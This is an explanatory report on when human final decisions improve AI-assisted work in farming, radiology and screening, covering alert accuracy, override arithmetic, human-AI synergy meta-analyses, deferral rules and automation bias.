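# Human final decisions in AI-assisted work: reliability and accountability

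## What does it mean to leave the final decision to a person?

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools that analyse images or sensor readings now help with work on farms, on inspection lines and in hospitals. Many are decision support, meaning software that informs a person's decision but does not itself trigger the action. A farmer, inspector, nurse or radiologist makes the final decision, which is the choice to treat, spray, reject, dispatch or recall. That person may depart from the AI output, and a final decision that does so is called an override.

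Dairy farming offers a simple example. Mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, is one of the main diseases of dairy cows. In *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026) followed nine German farms whose cows carried a sensor in the reticulum, a compartment of the stomach. The sensor records temperature and movement, and the maker's software compares the readings with what is normal for that cow. If they deviate suspiciously, the software issues an alert, an AI output that marks a case as needing a person's attention. Farm staff then examine the cow, usually test her milk as well, and decide whether to treat her and with what. Clinical mastitis, the form that visibly changes the milk or the udder, followed only 40 of the 102 alerts in the study, so staff could not rely on an alert alone to identify it.

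### Four arrangements

Flagging, as on these farms, is the simplest arrangement. The tool marks some cases, and the person often sees little besides the mark. The maker of the cow sensor does not disclose how its software weighs temperature against movement, and Pries and colleagues could not work out why a healthy cow had set off an alert.

Other tools recommend an answer, such as a diagnosis or a label, which the person accepts, changes or rejects. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls this the dominant way to pair predictive AI with human experts. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) lists many examples from experiments. In one, people judge whether something is a deepfake, see a model's prediction and may then revise their answer. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists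 in a Singapore hospital report 1,054 chest X-rays with such a tool. It showed each suspected finding as a tag with a heat map and a probability. The radiologists kept or removed the tags and could add their own findings.

It matters whether a physician sees the software's diagnosis before or after forming a view. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls these arrangements AI as first opinion and AI as second opinion. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) likewise separates trials in which the AI goes first from those in which the person does.

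A third group of tools orders a queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, but the software moves suspicious ones forward. The US Food and Drug Administration's device database, *Product Classification*, has a category for such triage software, which prioritises scans or notifies a clinician but passes on nothing else from its analysis of the image. Reordering appears to shorten turnaround time much more than notifying does. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which tools that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, against 7.6% for notifications. Faster reading does not necessarily speed up later steps, though. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a British trial with 93,326 chest X-rays, found that reports came sooner (a median of 34.1 hours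 instead of 47), but the time to a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis did not change.

The last arrangement uses the tool as a second or extra reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a Scottish screening service where two people routinely read each mammogram. The AI analysed the images of 10,889 women, and the readers did not see its opinion until they had finished. In 1,345 cases it suggested recalling a woman whom the human readers had cleared. Human reviewers then looked at those images again with the AI's opinion and the regions it had marked. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

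Real systems mix these arrangements. The Singapore hospital, for example, combined a reordered queue with suggested findings.

### Cases that the last word does not reach

On the German farms, staff made the final decision about cows that set off an alert. Seven of the nine farms used the alerts as their main means of detecting mastitis. Nobody examined the rest of the herd daily for the study, so Pries and colleagues could not estimate how many sick cows never set off an alert. Eight of the nine farms milked conventionally, so staff may still notice such a cow at milking. Where a robot does the milking, no milker is present, and a sick cow that sets off no alert is more likely to go unchecked.

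When AI reorders a queue, the loss is a longer wait. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the FDA, models a radiology department in which a tool moves forward scans that suggest a blocked large artery in the brain. The patients who can lose out are those whose blockage the tool misses and those with a different urgent condition that it does not target, such as bleeding beneath the membrane that covers the brain. The 12 cleared tools that the researchers identified had an average sensitivity of 92.4%, so about 8 in 100 patients with the blockage would wait with the unflagged cases.

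The size of the penalty depends on how busy the department is. If a single radiologist always finishes one scan before starting the next, dividing the model's formula for unflagged scans by its formula for flagged ones shows that unflagged scans wait on average 1/(1 − ρ) times as long, where ρ is the share of the radiologist's time that incoming work fills. At ρ = 0.8, which the researchers treat as a moderately busy clinic, the factor is five. The penalty also depends on the tool's settings. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, patients with bleeding waited less than about 15 minutes longer than they would have without the tool. When the simulated tool flagged far more scans, their extra wait grew to about 50 minutes. These results come from a model, not patients, and assuming a single radiologist makes both the savings and the delays close to the largest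 possible. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists as an open question how to handle positive cases that an algorithm has ranked low.

The live version of the Scottish second-reader design kept every human reading and only added reviews. De Vries and colleagues also simulated versions in which the AI replaced the second human reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. In those versions a person still makes the final decision, but only one person reads the case when the AI and the first reader agree on no recall. A deferral rule goes further by sending some cases to a person and letting the software settle the others, with no person deciding them.

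A person who opens a case may still look at it only briefly. In Scotland, 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less, and in Singapore the median reporting time for X-rays that the software had labelled normal fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. These times don't prove carelessness. The quick Scottish reviews still found three cancers, and easy cases should be quick to dismiss. The Singapore tool also drafted the report, which saves time however closely the radiologist looks at the X-ray. But Sridharan and colleagues did not assess diagnostic accuracy, so their study cannot show whether 12 seconds was enough.

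### How often is an alert right?

How much work the final decision involves depends heavily on how many alerts are wrong. This can be worked out from four counts: cases with the problem that did and did not draw an alert, and cases without the problem that did and did not draw one. For example, *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2010) puts clinical mastitis at about 4 cases per 10,000 milkings. It cites an international standard for milking robots that proposed a minimum sensitivity of 80% with a specificity above 99%. A tool exactly at those limits would produce the following average counts over 10,000 milkings.

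| | Mastitis | No mastitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3.2 | 100.0 | 103.2 |
| No alert | 0.8 | 9,896.0 | 9,896.8 |
| Total | 4 | 9,996 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool detects: 3.2 of 4, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the problem that the tool correctly leaves unflagged: 9,896 of 9,996, or 99%.
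- The base rate is how common the problem is among all the cases examined: 4 in 10,000, or 0.04%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 3.2 of 103.2, or about 3%.

So a tool that meets the proposed standard gives about 3 true alerts and 100 false ones. With *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for the base rate, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

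When the problem is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the example, even perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alerts to only 3.8%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.97%.

Farmers do not experience a tool's sensitivity and specificity directly. As Hogeveen and colleagues point out, they see alerts but never the true state of the whole herd. The burden of false alerts also depends on the setting. In a milking parlour, the cow is already in front of the milker, but on a farm with a milking robot, someone has to read the alert list, find the cow in the barn and fetch her.

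The unit of counting can greatly change the result. Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*, visited 114 Bavarian farms with milking robots in 2019 and 2020 and counted cows instead of milkings. Technicians found clinical mastitis in 3.4% of the cows. At that base rate, about 74% of alerts would be correct for a tool with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The robots of the time had much lower specificities, between 79% and 92% across four manufacturers. For the make with the highest sensitivity, the study's figures imply that about 18% of alerts were correct. The 2026 German study covers a newer, different kind of sensor, but it gives neither sensitivity nor specificity because the unflagged cows were not examined. A positive predictive value therefore means little unless its author also states what counts as one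 case, how common the problem was and how long after an alert the illness may appear.

### Following and rejecting the tool

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers judge people's use of AI advice. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself, which can lead a person to act on a wrong alert or miss something the tool did not flag. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice even when the algorithm's advice is at least as good.

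Counting overrides measures none of this. In the worked example, a farmer who ignored every alert would be right about 97% of the time but would leave untreated every sick cow the tool had found. The Singapore radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in only 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues plausibly read the removals as a sign of active oversight. But without an independent check of the images, nobody can tell how many removals were correct. It is also unclear whether additions were rare because the tool missed little or because the radiologists concentrated on what it had marked.

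Some errors are also hard to recognise at the moment of decision. Hogeveen and colleagues describe a cow that triggers an alert before she shows any signs of illness. The farmer examines her carefully, finds nothing, concludes that the alert was false and leaves her alone. Soon afterwards she falls ill, as the alert had correctly warned.

### Why keep a person in charge?

Responsibility for such errors includes accountability, the duty to explain and answer for a decision, and liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm. These duties can fall on different parties. For example, a radiologist may have to explain a missed tumour to the patient, while liability may fall on the deployer (the organisation or professional that uses the AI system) or the provider (which develops the system and puts it on the market).

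Evidence can support or undermine the usual arguments for leaving the final decision to a person. One argument is that people have information that the tool lacks. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes contextual understanding as a strength that clinicians bring to critical decisions and favors leaving them the final authority in high-risk settings. The Scottish reviewers did use context. In 53.6% of the flagged cases that they did not recall, their reason was that earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Follow-up will make it clearer whether they were right by showing which of these women develop cancer before their next screening.

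Another argument is that these decisions involve value judgments, such as how to weigh a missed cancer against a needless recall, or an untreated sick cow against unnecessary antibiotics, and many people think a person should make them. But part of that weighing happens before any case reaches the reader. The Scottish tool's vendor set four thresholds in advance, each with a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms, and a reader who decides case by case has no say in that balance.

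Where the law requires a human decision, an organisation must keep a person involved however accurate its software becomes. This requirement does not by itself establish how much the person must check before their approval legally counts as a decision.

Finally, people want someone to answer for the result. *Beyond AI advice* notes that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical accountability. It also describes a paradox in the usual arrangement, where the person keeps the final say but working from AI advice can erode the skill they need to exercise it well. It proposes instead that a person and the AI assess each case independently, with a second person breaking the tie when they disagree. This keeps the human judgement free of the AI's influence, but a person must still fully assess every case, which is the work many organisations buy these tools to reduce.

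## When does a person with an AI tool decide better than either alone?

A person who makes the final decision can change the result in two ways. They can correct a wrong AI answer, or they can replace a right answer with a wrong one. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, a short formula shows which effect is larger. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of all cases it gets right. Let *r* be the share of its right answers that the person keeps, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Then:

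final accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

The first term covers the right answers that survive the person's review, and the second covers the errors that the person repairs. The person improves on the AI alone only if they repair more answers than they spoil:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases, and the person keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. Final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, slightly below the tool's 0.90. In 1,000 cases, the person corrects 40 of the tool's 100 errors but changes 45 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones.

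The person in this example is not careless. But the tool gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so there are many more chances to do harm than good. Rearranging the condition makes this clearer:

*c* / (1 − *r*) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

At 90% accuracy, the person must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In the example, they are only eight times as likely. At 99% accuracy, the required ratio rises to 99. A person who keeps 99.5% of such a tool's right answers must correct 49.5% of its errors to break even.

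When there are only two answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so the condition means that more than half of all overrides must be right. In the example, fewer than half are right (40 of 85).

How often a person follows an AI tool says little about how well the two decide together. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. Every final decision is right if the person rejects only wrong answers, but just a third are right if the person rejects only right ones.

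Accepting wrong advice can be reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) considers a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. It proposes calling reliance appropriate whenever the person could expect the AI to do better than they would, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Someone who can't tell this AI's errors from its right answers will be most accurate if they always accept its advice, but then their review adds nothing to accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell apart the cases where the person should and shouldn't follow it.

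### Better than the person, worse than the tool

Suppose the person in the first example would get 80% of cases right without the tool. With it they get 89.5% right, but the tool alone would still do better. Researchers call this augmentation, which means the combination beats the person alone. Synergy means the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. A study that doesn't test the AI alone can show augmentation but not synergy.

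*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical studies that allow both comparisons. Doctors first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. The paper gives counts for every combination of right and wrong answers, which can be used to calculate *r* and *c*. Three of the studies show how much results can differ under this arrangement.

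| Study | AI alone (*a*) | Right answers kept (*r*) | Wrong answers corrected (*c*) | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80.2% | 80.0% | 66.3% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Spinal X-rays | 77.8% | 88.8% | 85.9% | 78.8% | 88.2% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 72.9% | 94.5% | 41.8% | 76.9% | 80.2% |

The endoscopists behaved almost exactly like the person in the worked example, and this produced a clear gain with an AI that was right 73% of the time. With the same values of *r* and *c*, a person would improve on any AI with an accuracy below about 88% but do worse than a more accurate one would alone. This assumes that people would treat a better tool the same way, which is doubtful because its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

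The radiologists reading knee scans corrected far more of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they also rejected one in five of its right answers. In 284 cases their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and they changed their answer in only 46 of them.

Doctors with AI did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. In those three, the doctors alone had been more accurate than the AI, while in the other four the AI had been more accurate. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Their counts suggest that much of the loss also came from doctors giving the AI too little weight. In all four unsuccessful studies, doctors whose first answer was wrong kept it more often than they switched to the AI's right answer. The evidence is limited because the AI was simulated in those four studies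 and the strong X-ray result rests on only 12 images.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. When some errors are worse than others, it helps to apply the formula separately to cases with the problem, where *a* is the tool's sensitivity, and to cases without it, where *a* is the tool's specificity. In the Scottish screening trial, for example, only 11 of the 55 extra recalls found cancer, so the AI-prompted reviews lowered accuracy. But a screening service may well accept four needless recalls for each extra cancer it finds.

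### When both miss the same cases

Having both a tool and a person check for cases can look much safer than it is. If each misses 10% of real cases and their failures are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1% of real cases. Independence means the person is as likely to catch a case the tool missed as any other case. If the person catches only 30% of the cases the tool missed, both miss 70% of 10%, or 7% of real cases.

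A person's overall miss rate can conceal how often they miss the same cases as the tool. Someone who misses 10% of all real cases might miss 70% of those the tool also misses and only about 3% of the rest. Testing the person and the tool separately would produce reassuring results for both without revealing this overlap.

A person and an AI tool make some of the same errors partly because some cases are hard for everyone, such as a blurred image or an early tumour. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that they may also err together if both have drawn on the same publications, data or accepted ideas. A person may also look less carefully after seeing that the tool found nothing.

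In the colorectal study, the endoscopists' first answers were wrong in 23% of all cases but in 48% of the cases that the AI got wrong. The endoscopists and the AI were both wrong in 13.0% of cases, about twice the 6.3% that independent errors would produce. The endoscopists had answered before seeing the AI's output, so its influence cannot explain the overlap. In the X-ray study, which had the largest gain, the errors were close to independent, with both wrong in 4.9% of cases against an expected 4.7%.

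The 1% figure also assumes that a detection by either the person or the tool is enough to act on. This rule produces more false alarms: if each wrongly flags 5% of healthy cases, independently of the other, together they wrongly flag 9.75%. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25% of healthy cases, but raises the share of missed cases from 10% for either alone to 19%. Campagner and colleagues' analysis suggests that requiring agreement can work better when the problem is rare, and acting on either signal can work better when it is common.

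### What the experiments found

The largest body of evidence on synergy from before generative AI became widespread comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average performances by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

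On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the result is directly relevant to the arrangement this report describes.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though people still did much better with the AI than without it.

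Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's 73% accuracy were the same across tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The AI left the same share of errors to correct in both tasks, so the people classifying birds must have been better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

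The type of task mattered too. Decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing a text, showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 results it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a small recent example, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care higher for medical validity when a physician had revised an AI draft than when a physician or AI had written the text alone. A writer can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no answer.

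The average is not a reliable forecast for any particular workplace. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of that variation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that all 370 results came from laboratory or online experiments. The AI systems also date from before mid-2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

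Many of the experiments also measured performance with a single accuracy score. The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) notes that even when the AI is more accurate on average, keeping a person involved may still make sense if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

### Could people learn to do better?

People can learn when to distrust a tool only if they find out when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the main task. The typical study lasted one session, with a median of 30 cases and no practice.

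Studies with such feedback tended towards synergy (*g* = 0.12) and those without it towards a loss (*g* = −0.17), but neither average was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Studies with explanations but no feedback showed a clear loss (*g* = −0.31), while those with both showed a possible gain (*g* = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48).

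These comparisons are suggestive at best. Only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback, and no study tested the same task with and without feedback. Other differences between the studies may therefore explain the effect, although its direction stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study features one at a time.

Feedback at work is also often worse than in a laboratory. A farmer who examines a cow after an alert may learn within minutes whether the alert was right. But nothing prompts the farmer to examine a cow that triggered no alert, and a radiologist may wait years to learn that a mammogram they cleared showed a cancer. Berger and colleagues themselves note that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

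### Newer AI, similar gap

Generative AI has not removed the gap between augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out outlying experiments shrank this difference to −0.20.

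The new analysis calls for caution for two reasons. First, AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and humans audited just 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models may make similar errors, so the second agent may have missed some. Second, the analysis excludes simple predictive models, so its results apply less to a mastitis sensor than to a chatbot that answers medical questions.

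Healthcare research appears more positive, partly because it often addresses an easier question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, and most reported benefits from working with AI. But the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

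In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This finding is promising but exploratory, and it does not establish cause. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work helps.

### Letting the software settle some cases

Deferral assigns each case to either the software or a person, so it requires a way to predict which is more likely to be right. Many tools already score how likely a case is to have the problem the tool looks for. Under a simple rule, the software clears cases with very low scores, marks those with very high scores as positive, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a person.

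The developer can build a more refined rule from past cases where the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true answer are all known. For each range of scores, the developer can check whether the AI or the clinicians were right more often, and assign future cases in that range to whichever was.

If *d* is the share of cases that go to a person, the accuracy of such a system is:

final accuracy = (1 − *d*) × AI's accuracy on the cases it settles + *d* × person's accuracy on the deferred cases

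Suppose the earlier tool, which is 90% accurate overall, is confident about four fifths of cases and right in 95% of them, but right in only 70% of the rest. If it defers the rest to people who get 80% of them right, final accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.92. This is better than the tool alone and better than the 89.5% from having a person review everything. But if the uncertain cases are hard for people too and they get only 65% right, accuracy falls to 89%. Deferral therefore helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases it defers, which their average accuracy does not reliably predict.

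Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a medical imaging AI and when to defer to a clinician. On a large set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual practice of two readers and an arbitrator, without missing a larger share of cancers, and it reduced clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial tools. These tests used past data in what the company called "hypothetical medical settings", so they could not show how clinicians would behave when using the system.

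Other tests from the same period had similar results, with smaller margins. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied the detection of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. When the AI went first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.7% for the AI alone and 80.8% for a physician alone. The gain over the AI alone is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. The AI could decide up to 79% of cases on its own. When the physician went first and deferred to the AI if unsure, accuracy was only 82.4%.

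Later systems have reduced the human share of the work further. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, on staging liver fibrosis, reports that deferral reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Deferral made use of a difference in skill, because radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at early fibrosis. According to the paper, however, it remains unclear when AI can reliably be used alone.

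In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that in a prospective study, which followed screening as it happened, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms and the AI excluded the rest as low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate by nearly as much, so about the same share of recalled women had cancer. This study gave the AI a larger role than the Swedish MASAI trial, in which a radiologist still read every mammogram.

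### What deferral gives up

Deferral does not catch the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. In the example with 92% accuracy, 80 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and 40 of those errors are in cases that no person saw. Giving people more time or better training would not prevent those 40.

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tried to use experts' time better by adding a measure of diagnostic uncertainty to the rule that decides which patients to send to them. In detecting fluid around the lungs, their rule sent 36% of patients to an expert, while an older rule had to send 69% to perform as well. They also considered situations in which the software gives many patients a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. A rule based only on low confidence will not send those patients to an expert.

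Deferral also removes the chance to combine what the person knows about a case with the AI's output on it. Campagner and colleagues point out that only one of the two produces the final judgement. A clinician who never opens a scan cannot compare it with an earlier one or notice a disease the tool was not built to find.

The people who remain have fewer easy cases in their caseload, and a rule based on their past accuracy may not hold for the new mix of cases or at the end of a long shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) deals with tiredness, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes over time.

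The AI's accuracy can change too, for instance after a clinic buys a new scanner. If a person reviews every case, they might notice a run of strange results. Under deferral, the organisation has to look for such errors deliberately, for example by sending people a random sample of the cases the software would otherwise decide. It also has to decide who is accountable for an error in a case that no person saw, since the only human choice behind it may have been where to set the threshold.

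## Why do people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, and what helps?

People who follow an AI tool more often usually accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones, while greater scepticism leads them to reject more of both. A remedy that only changes how often people follow the tool therefore reduces either over-reliance or under-reliance but increases the other. This can still help people who follow it far too often or far too rarely. For a larger gain, people need to get better at telling the tool's right answers from its wrong ones, and few of the remedies researchers have tried clearly achieve this.

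### Acting on a wrong alert

In their review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) divide the errors that automation bias produces into errors of commission, where people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where they miss something the tool did not flag.

Two experiments show how strongly wrong outputs can sway people who read medical images. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes the other experiment,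 in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, with and without AI marks, some of which pointed at harmless features.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans with a false mark rated unremarkable, mark hidden | Same scans, mark shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
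| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping readers. The aneurysm study compares each reader's ratings with and without the false marks, but it had only nine readers, so its differences between experience groups depend on very few people.

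*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI model instead of invented suggestions. Twenty-eight pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate in view. The AI brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. But practical decisions often depend on whether a sample reaches 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, and switching to the AI's side of that threshold did slightly more harm than good. In the 560 assisted readings, people switched from the wrong side to the right one 29 times and from the right side to the wrong one 38 times (about 7% of readings).

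The 7% is a share of all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right, so people gave in to wrong advice at a higher rate than 7%. However, nobody made a second estimate without the AI, so some of the 38 may reflect ordinary variation between two guesses at a number that is hard to estimate.

Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can also exaggerate its influence, because they sometimes make the same mistake unaided. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 online volunteers whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Every face came with a hint, attributed to an AI for some volunteers and to a human for others, and half of the hints were wrong. Volunteers with AI hints agreed with 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones on average. But the study's baseline accuracy without hints is 67%, so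 they would have misjudged about 13 of those faces anyway. The wrong hints therefore added about five errors, and a similar calculation suggests that the right hints prevented about four. Overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as without hints.

People's stated trust in advice is a poor guide to whether they follow it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a pilot study in which most participants were nurses. Participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Some of Pearson and colleagues' volunteers said they had always used the hints, but on average they agreed with only about 50 of the 80.

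People sometimes follow advice despite evidence against it. Digital Health Insights describes experiments published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2026, in which medical professionals assessed a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly sorted patients by how sensitive they were to the treatment. The professionals tended to trust its classification even when the results contradicted it.

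### Missing what the tool did not flag

Errors of omission are harder to study, because researchers must know what the tool missed. In fingerprint identification, software ranks possible matches and an examiner compares them. Pearson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that examiners wrongly accept more candidates near the top of the list and overlook more true matches further down.

A tool may also give no warning because nobody built it to detect the problem. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists discussed software that marks signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They found it made them faster but considered it deceptive because it did not check for other conditions, such as glaucoma and tumours.

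Many remedies cannot prevent these errors, because a warning or explanation attached to an alert appears only when there is an alert. Having the person examine the whole case before seeing any output can help, though even a careful first look can miss problems that are rare, as defects are on many inspection lines.

### Deciding before the advice appears

When advice comes first, it can act as an anchor, an early piece of information that gets too much weight in the final judgement. One response is to use an interface that makes people think before they can accept the advice, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function.

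Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the advice with an explanation. In the forcing designs, they had to either give their own answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

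The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on 3 of every 12 questions.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also followed less of the right advice. On questions the AI got wrong, participants still did much better with no AI.

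People rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the system and willingness to use it did not clearly differ. The designs mainly helped participants who said they enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, these participants' share of fully correct decisions, including the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

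The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the wait. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes over 100 cases, unless people use the time to study the case. Most of the extra reviews in the Scottish screening trial took 30 seconds or less, so such a wait could have doubled their length.

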